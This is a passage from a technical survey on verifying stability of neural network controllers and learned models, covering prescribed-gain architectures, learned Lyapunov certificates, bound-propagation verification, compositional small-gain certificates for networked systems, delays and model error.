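If three layers each have γ_iζ_i = 1, the formula bounds their combined amplification at a factor of eight. It then divides the output by eight even if the trained layers never amplify a signal that much.

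Massai and colleagues offer two versions of the linear system. The complete version can represent almost every system within the prescribed gain bound whose input, output and state have equal dimensions. Its matrix A is dense, so it must be simulated one step at a time. The diagonal version keeps A diagonal, which allows many time steps to be computed in parallel, but it can't represent every allowed system. In a test on a linear target with a gain of 3, the complete version matched that gain once the bound was moderately above 3. The diagonal version's gain stayed well below 3 even with larger bounds, and its fit to the target was worse at every bound tried.

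Both versions were also trained on Cascaded Tanks, a public benchmark for predicting the water level in two connected tanks.

| Version | Trainable parameters | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,358 | 0.316 ± 0.054 | 83 s |
| Diagonal | 1,385 | 0.430 ± 0.140 | 13 s |

These errors would place the two versions about 6th and 16th among the benchmark's published entries. That ranking is the only comparison with unconstrained models on this task, and it does not measure how much a strict gain limit would reduce accuracy, because training could adjust the gain bound. The diagonal version's speed also matters less in control, where a nonlinear plant usually has to be simulated step by step anyway.

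A prescribed L2 gain does not determine a decay rate. In these networks, the linear systems set the rate, because the layers form a chain that decays at about the rate of its slowest layer. Networks that need a long memory can therefore have a small gain and still settle slowly. Massai and colleagues tested targets with eigenvalues of magnitude up to 0.995, at which the response takes about 138 steps to halve.

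Zakwan and colleagues use the diagonal version as a controller. If the plant has a known gain ĝ, a controller with a gain below 1/ĝ satisfies the small-gain condition throughout training, so the engineer can optimise any objective without checking stability again. In their simulation, a single controller steered four wheeled robots to their goals without collisions. They give the robots' gain as 18.573 and prescribe a controller gain of about 1/18.57.

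The stability claim in this example is doubtful. Zakwan and colleagues' robot model adds each velocity command to the current position, so one brief command moves the robot permanently and the sum of its squared positions over time is infinite. The model therefore has no finite gain unless another controller already pulls the robot back, and the gain of 18.573 must refer to a different or modified model. The simulation is evidence that the controller performs well, but the small-gain theorem does not apply to the robots as described. Zakwan and colleagues also warn that a nonlinear plant's gain is hard to bound, and that estimates from finite simulations are too low to support a proof.

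### Training a Lyapunov function and searching for counterexamples

The last option handles plants that are unstable without control and networks of almost any form. The engineer trains two networks at once, a controller π and a Lyapunov function V, on a known model of the plant. The aim is that every state x in a chosen box with V(x) < r satisfies

V(x⁺) ≤ ρV(x),

and that x⁺ stays in the box. The set where V(x) < r is then a certified region of attraction. The designer usually builds the network for V so that it is zero at rest and positive elsewhere for any weights.

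Counterexample-guided training alternates between fitting and searching:

1. Sample states from the box and adjust both networks to reduce any violation of the inequality at those states.
2. Search the box for states that still violate it, for example by following the gradient of the violation uphill.
3. Add these counterexamples to the training set and return to the first step.
4. When the search finds nothing, run a verifier over the whole box. If the verifier returns a counterexample, add it and continue training.

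Training needs an extra term that rewards a large certified region. Without one, the networks could satisfy the condition by making V exceed r almost everywhere, which would leave almost no states in the region.

Passing the search in step 2 proves nothing about the states between the samples. An engineer can use a Lipschitz constant to cover those states, but this takes too many samples in high dimensions. Suppose the violation changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, and every sample satisfies the inequality with a margin of 0.1. Each sample then covers the points within 0.01 of it. A square of side 2 needs 10,000 samples, and a ten-dimensional cube of side 2 needs 10²⁰.

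*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses an SMT solver as the verifier. The solver checks intervals instead of single points for any state that breaks the Lyapunov conditions. If it returns "unsatisfiable", that proves no such state exists. The paper restricts the proof to a bounded box because no algorithm can settle every such question over an unbounded space when the formulas contain functions such as sine or tanh. It also excludes a small ball around the resting state from the search and proves stability there from the linearised equations.

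### How a verifier bounds a network over a region

A bound-propagation verifier starts with a box of states and computes upper and lower bounds on each intermediate result, one operation at a time. An example is the toy plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = −0.7x, V = |x| and ρ = 0.9, over the box from x = 1 to x = 2. Here 1.2x lies between 1.2 and 2.4, and u between −1.4 and −0.7, so adding the intervals gives an upper bound of 1.7 on x⁺. The proof fails because it requires a bound of at most 0.9, the value of ρV at x = 1. The true maximum of x⁺ is only 1.0, reached at x = 2, where up to 1.8 would be allowed.

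The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of x as unrelated. Linear bound propagation tightens it by keeping each bound as a linear function of the original input, and here it finds x⁺ = 0.5x exactly. A ReLU is nonlinear when its input z ranges from −1 to 3, but its output lies between 0 and 0.75(z + 1), and the verifier carries these linear bounds through the later layers.

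If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the box and tries again on each part, a method called branch and bound. In the toy example, plain intervals work on any box from a to a + h if h is at most a/3, so three boxes cover the range from 1 to 2. Boxes must be smaller closer to the resting state because the margin shrinks with the state, while the looseness depends on the width of the box. Covering the range from 0.001 to 1 takes 25 boxes, and no finite number of boxes reaches zero, so Hu and colleagues need a separate proof near the resting state.

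Training on single counterexamples does not favor networks whose bounds are easy to compute. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains on boxes in the state space and reduces the verifier's upper bound on the violation in each, which is possible because bound propagation consists of differentiable operations. After each pass through the data, the method halves every box it could not verify, along whichever coordinate lowers the training loss most, so small boxes concentrate in the difficult parts of the state space. It also trains on the worst state that a gradient search finds in each box. A full verifier makes the final check, starting from the boxes that training produced.

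The hardest test was a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, which researchers usually model with six state variables. When the controller could measure the full state, verification took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the best earlier method, and the certified region was 16 times as large. When the controller relied on an observer, verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, and the region was 164 times as large. If these ratios compare volumes, a region 16 times as large in six dimensions is about 1.6 times as wide in each direction.

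A certificate of this kind gives a decay rate and a region but no gain. To find the gain ψ needed to include the module in a network, the engineer could add the input to the verifier's variables and prove V(x⁺) ≤ ρV(x) + ψ|u| over a box of states and inputs, though this adds dimensions to the search. The earlier formula ψ = ℓL, based on Lipschitz constants, takes less computation but often gives a much larger ψ.

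### Contraction for a ten-state drone

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, apply bound propagation to contraction in continuous time. They train a controller together with a contraction metric M(x), which may vary with the state. Verification must then show that, at every state in the region, a 10 × 10 matrix built from M and the closed-loop Jacobian guarantees that the gap between nearby trajectories shrinks.

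The order of the arithmetic can determine whether a proof succeeds. In a one-dimensional example, two algebraically equal formulas give the intervals −5.75 to 1.5 and −5 to 0. The proof needs an upper bound of zero or less, so only the second formula works. The method uses the matrix version of that formula, which combines related terms before multiplying.

Bound propagation returns an interval for each of the matrix's 100 entries. Checking every combination of endpoints would take more than 10³⁰ tests, but a theorem published by Jiri Rohn in 1994 reduces this to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. The number of tests still doubles with each added state, reaching about a million for 20 states and a billion for 30.

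The plant is a full quadrotor model whose states are position, velocity, thrust and three angles. The certified region allows positions within 10 metres of the origin and velocities up to 5 metres a second along each axis, roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees, yaw up to 90 degrees, and thrust within a third of the drone's weight. Both networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training began with a tiny region and enlarged it each time the proof succeeded. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer, including 62 seconds to compile the program.

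The proof guarantees less than the size of this region suggests. The contraction inequality holds at every state in the region, but it guarantees that two trajectories approach each other only while they and the shortest path between them remain inside. Harapanahalli and colleagues do not prove that trajectories stay inside, and some in their simulations left the region before returning and settling on the commanded path.

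The full guarantee does hold for a smaller set of starting states, whose size can be calculated from the constants. The weighted distance shrinks like e^(−0.1t), halving about every seven seconds. It lies between 1 and √50 ≈ 7.1 times ordinary distance, so ordinary distance could first grow by a factor of 7.1. The nearest edge of the region is 0.39 radians of roll or pitch from level hover. Dividing by 7.1 gives 0.056, or a start about 5.6 centimetres or 3.2 degrees from hover. By the same constants, the certificate covers a lasting disturbance of only about 0.0055 metres a second squared. These figures use only the extreme values of the learned metric, so the metric may support better ones. But a designer composing this module with others has to calculate such figures and can't rely on the width of the certified region.

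### Matrix certificates for implicit networks

If the plant is linear, a matrix inequality can certify a trained controller without splitting the state space. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, use controllers whose hidden neurons η solve an equation,

η = φ(Wη + Uy),  u = Vη + Ky,

where y is the measurement and V is a weight matrix here. Ordinary layered networks are the special case in which each neuron depends only on earlier ones. In general the neurons form loops within a single time step, so the equation might have no solution or several. A spectral radius of |W| below 1 guarantees exactly one. This is the small-gain condition applied to neurons instead of modules.

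One method trains the controller in simulation while keeping the row sums of |W| below 1. It then fixes the weights and searches for a quadratic Lyapunov function, using slope constraints on the activations as in the previous section. If the search fails, training resumes with a penalty for violating the Lyapunov conditions, but this cycle is not guaranteed to produce a certificate.

The certified example is very small. The plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u, and the controller has two neurons with slopes between 0.5 and 1 and hand-chosen weights. The certificate bounds a slightly discounted sum of squared states and commands at 1.30 times the squared starting distance, while the exact factor is 1.07. It also implies that the state shrinks to at most 0.49 of its size per step, while it actually shrinks to less than 0.02. The example shows that the method can handle loops between neurons but provides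 no evidence about large networks.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui separate proved results from sampled ones. For a plant with two states and a limited actuator, they estimate a network controller's cost at 1.358 ± 0.007 from 200,000 simulated starts. The best linear controller in their search had a cost of 3.347. They present this comparison as an illustration because the network's cost is a sample average and the search might have missed a better linear controller.

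### Comparing the methods

| | Condition on the weights | Prescribed gain | Train and verify over a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks covered | recurrent layers f(Ax + Bu) and loops of them | special architectures, with any weights | any network that the verifier can bound |
| Main loss of precision | restricted P | product of worst-case layer gains | loose bounds, which smaller boxes tighten |
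| Main cost | a matrix inequality that grows with the number of neurons | slower training, no later check | grows steeply with the number of states |
| Where the proof holds | all states | all states | certified region |

A local proof is sometimes the better choice. The unstable plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u, with commands limited to magnitude 1, has no globally stabilising controller, so any certificate for it must be local. A nonlinear controller also provably outperforms linear ones on this plant. Calafiore and El Ghaoui show that a two-neuron network, which reacts strongly near equilibrium and saturates further out, has an average summed squared deviation of 0.361 for initial states spread evenly between −1 and 1. No linear controller that respects the command limit can get below 0.417, even if it has memory.

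For a predictor, or a controller attached to an already stable plant, a prescribed gain is usually most convenient because retraining cannot invalidate it. The weight condition suits an existing network, and a controller for an unstable nonlinear plant generally needs a regional proof. The largest regional proof described here is for a system with ten states, so a larger system would have to be built from separately certified modules or use certificates trained jointly for many modules, which the next section covers.

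### Rounded arithmetic

All these theorems assume exact real numbers, but verifiers and controllers use rounded ones. Rounding in the verifier can make a slightly violated inequality appear proved. Interval-based SMT solvers typically prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Fast GPU verifiers usually use ordinary rounding, so their proofs are reliable only if the inequality holds by a margin larger than the rounding error. Shi and colleagues train for a small positive margin. Harapanahalli and colleagues accept a region when the training loss reaches zero, which does not guarantee a positive margin.

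Calafiore and El Ghaoui handled numerical error well in their small example. They rounded the certificate to four decimal places and then checked the rounded version. The largest eigenvalue was −0.0000223, which is much further from zero than the double-precision error for numbers of this size, around 10⁻¹⁵.

Rounding in the controller acts as a disturbance. If commands between −10 and 10 are stored as 8-bit numbers, each can be off by up to 0.039. When this error is added at every step to the loop x⁺ = 0.5x, the state ends up within 0.078 of zero, but with a decay rate of 0.99 the bound grows to 3.9. A proof of convergence that assumes no disturbances doesn't cover this error, so the certificate needs a known gain from disturbance to state.

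Rounding can also invalidate the composition. Zakwan and colleagues report a plant gain of 18.573 but set the controller's gain to 1/(18.57 + 0.001), so the product of the reported gains is 1.0001, just above the limit of 1. Setting the controller's gain 1% lower would have kept the product below 1.

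## Learned certificates for networks of many modules

A platoon of 50 cars with two state variables per car has 100 in total, ten times as many as the largest system with a regional proof in the previous section. A single Lyapunov function for the platoon would need training samples that cover all 100 dimensions, and a verifier that split each coordinate's range in half once would already have to check 2¹⁰⁰ boxes, about 10³⁰. Researchers therefore train one small function V_i for each module and combine these functions through a small-gain condition, so each check involves only a module and its neighbours.

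### The size of a composed certificate

*Overcoming the curse of dimensionality for approximating Lyapunov functions* (Grüne, 2020) analyzes how many neurons a network needs to approximate a Lyapunov function of n variables to within an error ε. For general functions with bounded slopes, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−n) neurons, and no better bound is possible.

If the system satisfies a small-gain condition, it has a Lyapunov function that is a sum of terms, each depending on the state of one module. The network can approximate each term separately. Suppose no module has more than d state variables. Approximating one term within ε/n takes on the order of (n/ε)^d neurons, and there are at most n terms, so the total is on the order of

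n^(d+1) ε^(−d).

If we take d = 2 and ε = 0.1 and ignore constant factors, a system with 20 state variables needs 800,000 neurons instead of 10²⁰, and one with 40 needs 6.4 million instead of 10⁴⁰. The count still grows exponentially with d, so the saving depends on the modules being small. The designer does not need to know the modules in advance, because an extra linear layer with about nd neurons can separate them, even if they appear only after a linear change of coordinates.

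The theorem concerns storage and does not guarantee that training finds the right weights or that the result passes a verifier. The output of a network within ε of a true Lyapunov function can still increase along trajectories near the equilibrium, where the true function is smaller than ε. A follow-up paper, *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (Grüne, 2020), adds a training algorithm and tests it in up to ten dimensions.

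### NeurISS: trained but not verified

Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, trained a controller and a Lyapunov function for each module of a network. They call the method NeurISS. Each controller uses only its own module's state. In continuous time, the condition on module i is

if V_i ≥ χV_j for every neighbour j, then V̇_i ≤ −cV_i,

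where c is positive and χ lies between 0 and 1. The lemma also allows nonlinear χ, but the trained version uses a single number per module.

This is enough because the module with the largest V at any moment has a V greater than χ times that of any neighbour, so its V must be falling. The largest V in the network therefore keeps falling, and every module returns to rest. This condition is the "max" form of the small-gain condition, and each module's part of it can be checked without information about distant modules.

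An if–then condition has no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two penalties. One grows when V_i exceeds χ times the largest neighbouring V, and the other grows when V_i falls too slowly. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two, plus a term that keeps V_i near zero at the target and another that keeps the controller close to a conventional controller. In any joint state, the module with the largest V incurs the first penalty even if its V falls as fast as required, so the loss can never reach zero and its value does not show whether the condition holds.

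A certificate for a small network can carry over to a larger one. In the truck example, a lead truck drives freely and a tail truck keeps the platoon's total length roughly constant. The trucks between them are controlled to space them evenly, and each senses only its own speed and the gaps in front and behind. Suppose a certificate exists for five controlled trucks, with one V and one controller shared by the middle three. In a longer platoon, the front and rear controlled trucks keep their own V and controller, and every truck between them uses the shared ones. Each truck is then in the same situation as a truck in the five-truck platoon, so the same inequalities hold. The published argument matches the second truck of the long platoon with the third of the short one, but the trucks in front of these two may have different Vs. Matching it with the second truck of the short platoon instead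 repairs the argument.

The simulations covered two power-grid problems, a platoon of five trucks and a formation of four drones. NeurISS earned the highest reward in three of the four. On a network of five microgrids it came second, with 2,027 against 2,235 for a reinforcement learning method that also learns a Lyapunov function. The trained controllers then ran unchanged on 100 trucks and 100 drones. In both, NeurISS tracked the target more closely than a conventional linear controller and a multi-agent reinforcement learning method, with errors up to 75% below those of reinforcement learning. NeurISS was not compared with a centralised controller at this scale, because training one for 100 drones would have taken about 250 hours.

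Nobody formally verified these certificates. The paper's introduction describes the controllers as "certifiably stable", but according to its conclusion, training used finitely many samples and produced only "candidate" Lyapunov functions. A candidate reused on a larger network is still unverified. The runs with 100 modules are therefore evidence of good performance in the situations simulated, and a verifier would still have to prove that the theory's conditions hold.

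### Twenty dimensions, checked in pairs

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, verified their neural Lyapunov functions on a network of ten oscillators with two state variables each. Each oscillator alone returns to rest from a limited region, and it is weakly connected to a few others, with connection strengths below 0.1. The network has no controller and no disturbance.

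They trained each V_i on its oscillator in isolation by fitting it to Zubov's equation, whose solution rises from 0 at rest to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. An SMT solver then checked the connected network in two parts:

1. Near rest, it bounded the nonlinear terms and the connections for simple quadratic functions. These bounds form a matrix Λ, the continuous-time counterpart of a gain matrix. If some list of positive sizes p makes every component of Λp negative, trajectories that start within those sizes converge to rest.
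2. Further out, it assumed that every V_j is at most v_j and proved that each V_i falls at some minimum speed while it is between c_i and v_i. All trajectories must then reach the smaller set, where every V_i is at most c_i. Repeating this step links a large region to the one near rest.

The checks can stay small because the solver can bound each neighbour's effect on V̇_i separately, then confirm that V̇_i is negative even when the worst-case effects of all neighbours are added together. Each of these queries involves at most two oscillators, or four state variables.

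In the network with fewer connections, neural Lyapunov functions gave certified levels of V_i that were 27% to 33% of those for the isolated oscillators. Polynomial Lyapunov functions, an older alternative, reached only 15%, although the two types had performed similarly on single oscillators. In a denser network, neural functions reached 21% to 23% and polynomials 9%, but the neural functions with two layers of 20 neurons failed to certify any region. Successful network runs took 5 to 13 hours on a 32-core processor, whereas checking one isolated oscillator took from one minute to about half an hour.

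Liu and colleagues say that a single check of all 20 dimensions is beyond current solvers. They did not run one, so the comparison rests on the solvers' known limits.

### Training the functions and the gain matrix together

Zhou and colleagues combine learned controllers, disturbances and formal verification. They look for functions V_i and a gain matrix Γ that satisfy their row-sum condition for scalable ISS, which appeared in the section on chains. The condition bounds each module's next V by a weighted sum of current V's plus a disturbance term, and requires every row of Γ to add up to at most 1 − ε.

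Training adjusts Γ along with the V_i. Entries for unconnected modules are fixed at zero, and the others cannot be negative. After each adjustment, the program rescales every row to sum to 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, the row (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) becomes (0.38, 0.32, 0.25). This rescaling guarantees the small-gain condition, so training only has to make the inequalities true. Scaling up a row with a small sum also makes its inequality easier to satisfy. The weights are not adjustable, but joint training makes up for this because it can rescale the V_i so that equal weights work.

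Training starts from existing controllers, learned by reinforcement learning or by imitating a conventional controller, and a penalty keeps them close to their original behaviour. When the verifier finds a violation at some state, the program adds 20 slightly altered copies of that state to the training data and trains again. The platoon needed two rounds of training, the drones three and the microgrids six.

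The verifier checks the inequality for one module at a time, over that module's state, its neighbours' states and its disturbance. Adding modules increases the number of queries but not their size, provided each module still has few neighbours. The inequality must also hold with a margin for errors in the learned model, which the next section covers. No margin is possible at the equilibrium, where every V is zero, so the proof can cover only states outside a small region around that point.

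Zhou and colleagues also assume that states stay within a bounded operating region. If every state with all V_i ≤ r lies inside that region, a designer can confirm the assumption with the disturbance limit for local certificates, which here is ψw_max ≤ εr.

### Reusing a verified certificate

Four theorems reduce the number of modules that need checking, under strict conditions.

- **Copying to another network.** A certified network's functions also work for a new network if each new module corresponds to a different certified module with identical dynamics and exactly matching neighbours. The new network therefore cannot have more modules than the certified one. In a one-way platoon, for example, the theorem covers the first ten cars of a certified 50 but not the reverse.
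- **Sharing between equivalent modules.** Two modules can share one function if some rearrangement of the whole network swaps them and leaves all connections and dynamics unchanged. In a ring of identical modules, one check is enough. In a star, it takes one check for the hub and one for a leaf. A one-way chain has no such rearrangement, because each car has a different number of cars ahead of it.
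- **Covering a range of parameters.** If the next state depends linearly on uncertain parameters and each V_i is convex, a check at the extreme parameter values covers everything between them. With ten independent parameters, there are 1,024 combinations of extremes. NeurISS has a similar lemma that does not need convexity, because in continuous time V̇ is itself linear in the dynamics.
- **Extending a network.** If the existing modules do not react to the new ones, only the new ones need checking. A car that joins the rear of a one-way platoon meets this condition.

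As stated, the copying and sharing theorems do not extend a certificate from a short one-way chain to a long one, but the missing step is simple. If two cars have the same dynamics and the same V, and the cars ahead of them also share a V, then the two cars' inequalities are identical and one proof covers both.

This kind of reuse had a large effect on run times, which include both training and verification:

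| System | Modules | Checking every module | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | 10 | 1,773 s | 1,108 s |
| Platoon | 50 | over 4 hours | 1,108 s |
| Drones | 6 | over 4 hours | 1,200 s |
| Drones | 20 | over 4 hours | 1,210 s |
| Microgrids | 10 | over 4 hours | 920 s |
| Microgrids | 50 | over 4 hours | 1,051 s |

In simulation, Zhou and colleagues varied the lead car's speed with a period of 15 seconds and measured the largest amplification from one car to the next. With a swing of 7 m/s, the largest amplification factor was 4.6 for the original controller, 1.12 for a NeurISS controller and 0.993 for the verified controller. Zhou and colleagues describe the loss of control performance as minimal but give no figures for it.

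### Delayed messages

*Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) extends the method to networks in which a neighbour's state arrives up to τ steps late. The paper requires the usual inequality for module i only when V_i is large compared with recent values, meaning that no V of module i or its neighbours exceeded pV_i during the last τ steps, for some fixed p above 1.

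This condition does not guarantee stability, because it places no limit on the next V_i when the recent past was larger. Take two modules with a delay of one step and p = 2:

x⁺ = 0.1x + 2·max(0, |y₋| − 2|x|),  y⁺ = 0.1y + 2·max(0, |x₋| − 2|y|),

where x₋ and y₋ are the values one step earlier. If neither earlier value exceeds 2|x|, then x⁺ = 0.1x, so V = |x| satisfies the requirement, and the same holds for y. But if both states were 1 a step ago and are 0 now, they go on to 2, 0.2, 3.22, 0.32, 5.18 and so on, growing by 61% every two steps. The published proof shows that the current V_i is small in such cases and overlooks the next one.

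A simpler condition does work. Suppose that at every step

V_i⁺ ≤ γ_iiV_i + Σ_{j≠i} γ_ij·(largest V_j over the last τ + 1 steps) + ψ|w_i|,

again with row sums of at most 1 − ε. Let M be the largest V of any module over the last τ + 1 steps. Every new V is at most (1 − ε)M + ψw_max. Without disturbances, M therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε at least once every τ + 1 steps. The ultimate bound is still ψw_max/ε, but convergence is slower. For 1 − ε = 0.9 and τ = 5, the guaranteed rate is about 0.983 per step.

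The extension improves the reuse theorem by matching each module and its neighbours separately, so that a small network's certificate can serve a larger one. It also restricts the check to delay histories that the system can reach from a chosen set of starting conditions. With both changes, run times stayed almost constant as networks grew. A platoon took about 380 seconds with either 10 or 50 cars, and 50 microgrids took about 2,000 seconds. Without reuse, 10 cars took about 4,700 seconds and 50 exceeded the five-hour time limit. Every run exceeded the time limit when the restriction on histories was removed.

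The simulations also give a rough measure of performance loss. They compare tracking errors under delay for the original controller, the earlier scalable-ISS method and the new one:

| Test | Original | Scalable ISS, no delay | Delay extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon, 7 m/s swing | 2.23 | 1.97 | 1.78 |
| Drones, 3 m/s swing | 34.712 | 34.710 | 34.698 |
| Microgrids, 0.5 rad/s start | 0.082 | 0.119 | 0.072 |

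The earlier method improved the platoon's performance but raised the microgrids' error by 45%, so certification can worsen performance considerably when the certificate leaves out delays in the real system. The drone results hardly differ.

### Gain budgets by design

An alternative is to give each module a limit on its gain before training, using networks with a prescribed gain like those in the previous section. Let module i receive the other modules' outputs with connection strengths m_ij, and let g_i be its gain. If

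g_i·Σ_j |m_ij| ≤ 1 − ε

for every module, the small-gain argument bounds the largest output by g_max|w|/ε, where g_max is the largest g_i and |w| the largest disturbance.

For example, a module that models one of three connected water tanks might receive the other two levels with strengths 1 and 0.5. With ε = 0.1, its gain can take any value up to (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.6 during training, and the network stays stable for any weights. Massai and colleagues build networks with gain limits of this kind and have applied them to a three-tank benchmark. The benchmark tests how well the constrained network can fit a system, while the stability bound follows from the construction.

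| Method | Assumes | Proves | Leaves to simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurISS | exact equations of each module | nothing about the trained functions | stability and tracking |
| Pairwise checks by Liu and colleagues | exact equations, modules stable alone, no disturbance | convergence from a region in 20 dimensions | response to disturbances |
| Jointly trained V_i and Γ | bounded model error, states that stay in a region | a disturbance bound for any number of modules | control performance |
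| Delay extension | bounded delays | a conditional decrease, too weak for stability | stability under delay |
| Gain budgets | known connection strengths | a finite gain for any weights | accuracy and performance |

### Adding or replacing a module

A new module needs its own verified inequality, with a row sum of at most 1 − ε. Any existing module that the new one affects needs a new check. It may also need retraining, because the rescaling has already brought its row sum to the limit. Its other coefficients must shrink to allow one for the new connection, and the old V_i may not satisfy the tighter inequality.

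When no existing module reacts to the new ones, the old proofs remain valid, but the time saved depends on how long training takes. Zhou and colleagues added five cars to a verified platoon of five. Reusing the old proofs cut verification from 236 to 61 seconds, but the total fell only from 1,868 to 1,653 seconds because training took most of the time. Adding one drone to three took 360 seconds with reuse instead of 706.

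As with any small-gain certificate, replacing a controller requires one new check if the old V_i still works. If the old V_i fails, the designer also has to recheck the module's neighbours. In the pairwise method, a new oscillator adds one query for itself and up to two for each connection. If its effect stops a neighbour's V from falling, the designer has to lower the certified levels and repeat the outer steps for the whole network. With gain budgets, a new connection of strength 0.3 would lower the tank module's budget from 0.6 to 0.5, and only a module whose trained gain exceeds its new budget has to change.

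Removing a module is safe if its neighbours then behave as though its state were zero. A controller that keeps using the last message from a removed module does not meet this condition, because the old value acts as a constant disturbance that the certificate may not cover.

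## When the real plant differs from the learned model

A Lyapunov function checked on a learned model proves that the model is stable. The real plant's dynamics differ slightly from the model's, so its next state is the model's prediction plus an error. If the error is small enough, a weaker version of the guarantee still holds for the plant. Bounding that error is usually the hard part, and it has to be done again whenever the controller or the model changes.

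### From the model to the plant

Let f̃ be the learned model of the closed loop and f the plant under the same controller. Suppose their next states never differ by more than ε. If V has Lipschitz constant L_V, this error changes V by at most L_Vε, so

V(f(x)) ≤ V(f̃(x)) + L_Vε ≤ ρV(x) + L_Vε.

This is the disturbance inequality with the model's error as the disturbance, so the ultimate bound on V is L_Vε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.95, L_V = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.4.

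No better bound is possible without more information about the error. The model x⁺ = 0.95x with V = 2|x| has these constants, and the plant x⁺ = 0.95x + 0.01 is within the allowed error. The plant settles at x = 0.2, where V is exactly 0.4. The model settles at 0, so the two resting points are 0.2 apart, which is twenty times the one-step error of 0.01.

Exact convergence survives if the error shrinks with the state. If |f(x) − f̃(x)| ≤ κ|x| and V(x) ≥ c₁|x|, then

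V(f(x)) ≤ (ρ + L_Vκ/c₁)V(x),

and the plant is exponentially stable when κ is below c₁(1 − ρ)/L_V. In the example c₁ is also 2, so κ must be below 0.05. An error of 2% of the distance from rest slows the proven rate from 0.95 to 0.97. To satisfy such a bound, a model must have exactly the right resting point and nearly the right slopes there.

A proportional error acts as an extra feedback path, and in a network it adds to the entries of the gain matrix. The example from the small-gain section, Γ = [0.5, 0.8; 0.2, 0.5], has a spectral radius of 0.9. If V_i = |x_i| and each module's model can be wrong by 5% of its own state plus 5% of its neighbour's, every entry rises by 0.05 and the spectral radius becomes 1.01, so the composition fails.

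### Accurate predictions with the wrong verdict

Even a model that predicts the plant's next state perfectly can give the wrong answer about stability. Abduweili and Liu (2026), in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, study models that add learned features to the state x so that the extended state z approximately follows linear equations, z⁺ = Az + Bu. A standard linear method supplies a controller u = −Kz, and the eigenvalues of A − BK show whether it stabilises the model. In that check, the model uses its own predicted features to make the next prediction, but the robot's controller recomputes the features from the measured state at every step.

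Take the toy plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u and a single feature s that equals x near rest. Suppose training produces

x⁺ = 0.2x + s + u,  s⁺ = 0.5s.

The first equation predicts the next state exactly because s equals x on the real plant. Without control, the model is stable, with eigenvalues of 0.2 and 0.5, but the plant's state grows by 20% a step. The error is in the second equation, which halves the feature instead of letting it grow with x.

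Abduweili and Liu found the same failure in simulations of four systems that are unstable without control. All 40 controllers from the standard method stabilised their models but left the simulated plant unstable near the target. In one run, the model predicted that a double cart-pole would recover from a 0.6-degree tilt, but the simulated plant fell over.

They also prove when the model's verdict carries over. Let J be the matrix of slopes of z with respect to x at rest, and F the matrix that governs small deviations of the real loop. The mismatch is

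E = JF − (A − BK)J.

If v is an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ, then (λI − (A − BK))Jv = Ev. When E is zero, every eigenvalue of the real loop is therefore an eigenvalue of the model, so if the model is stable, the plant is stable near rest. When E is not zero, a stable model still implies this if E is smaller than the smallest change to A − BK that would put an eigenvalue on the unit circle. In the toy example, E has size 0.7 and that smallest change is about 0.3, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

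A model whose architecture keeps A stable for any weights therefore cannot match the plant's slopes at an unstable resting point, however much data it is trained on.

Abuduweili and Liu address this by estimating the plant's slopes near the target from recorded data and building A and B so that they always reproduce the estimate. All 40 resulting controllers stabilised the simulated plants. At the target, the controller matches an ordinary linear controller designed for the estimated slopes, so the learned features can improve performance only further away.

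### Measuring the error on a grid

The jointly trained network certificates of Zhou and colleagues allow for model error by requiring each module's inequality to hold on the model with a margin δ to spare. The margin must satisfy

δ ≥ L_V(ε̂ + ½(L_f + L_f̃)|Δ|).

Here ε̂ is the largest error found on a grid of sample points, and |Δ| is the diagonal of one grid cell, so no point is further than ½|Δ| from a sample. Between samples the error grows at a rate of at most L_f + L_f̃, the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the plant and the model. The factor L_V converts the error in the state into an error in V.

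The grid has to cover the module's own state, its neighbours' states and its disturbance. A module with two state variables, one similar neighbour and a single disturbance already needs five dimensions. If each coordinate runs from −1 to 1 and L_f + L_f̃ = 2, keeping the grid's contribution to the error at 0.01 takes this many points:

| Dimensions | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 42 million |
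| 5 | 18 trillion |
| 7 | about 10¹⁹ |

A learned controller inside the loop multiplies the grid term by 1 + L_π, where L_π is the controller's Lipschitz constant. If L_π = 9, the grid must be ten times finer to compensate, which in five dimensions means 100,000 times as many points. Zhou and colleagues began training with 30,000 state pairs. A five-dimensional grid of that size has about eight points per axis and would contribute about 0.56 to the error. They don't state the margin they used in their experiments, so it is unclear how much model error the certificates cover.

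No margin is possible at the resting point, where every V is zero. Zhou and colleagues require one throughout the operating region, including near rest, so no function can satisfy their condition as written. It can be replaced by a weaker one: if the inequality holds on the model without a margin, the plant satisfies it with L_Vε added, where ε is the bracket in the formula for δ. For row sums of at most 0.95, the largest V in the network is then eventually no larger than (ψw_max + L_Vε)/0.05. With the earlier numbers, the model's error contributes 0.4 to this bound, however many modules there are. The state stays near rest, but it need not return there when the disturbances stop.

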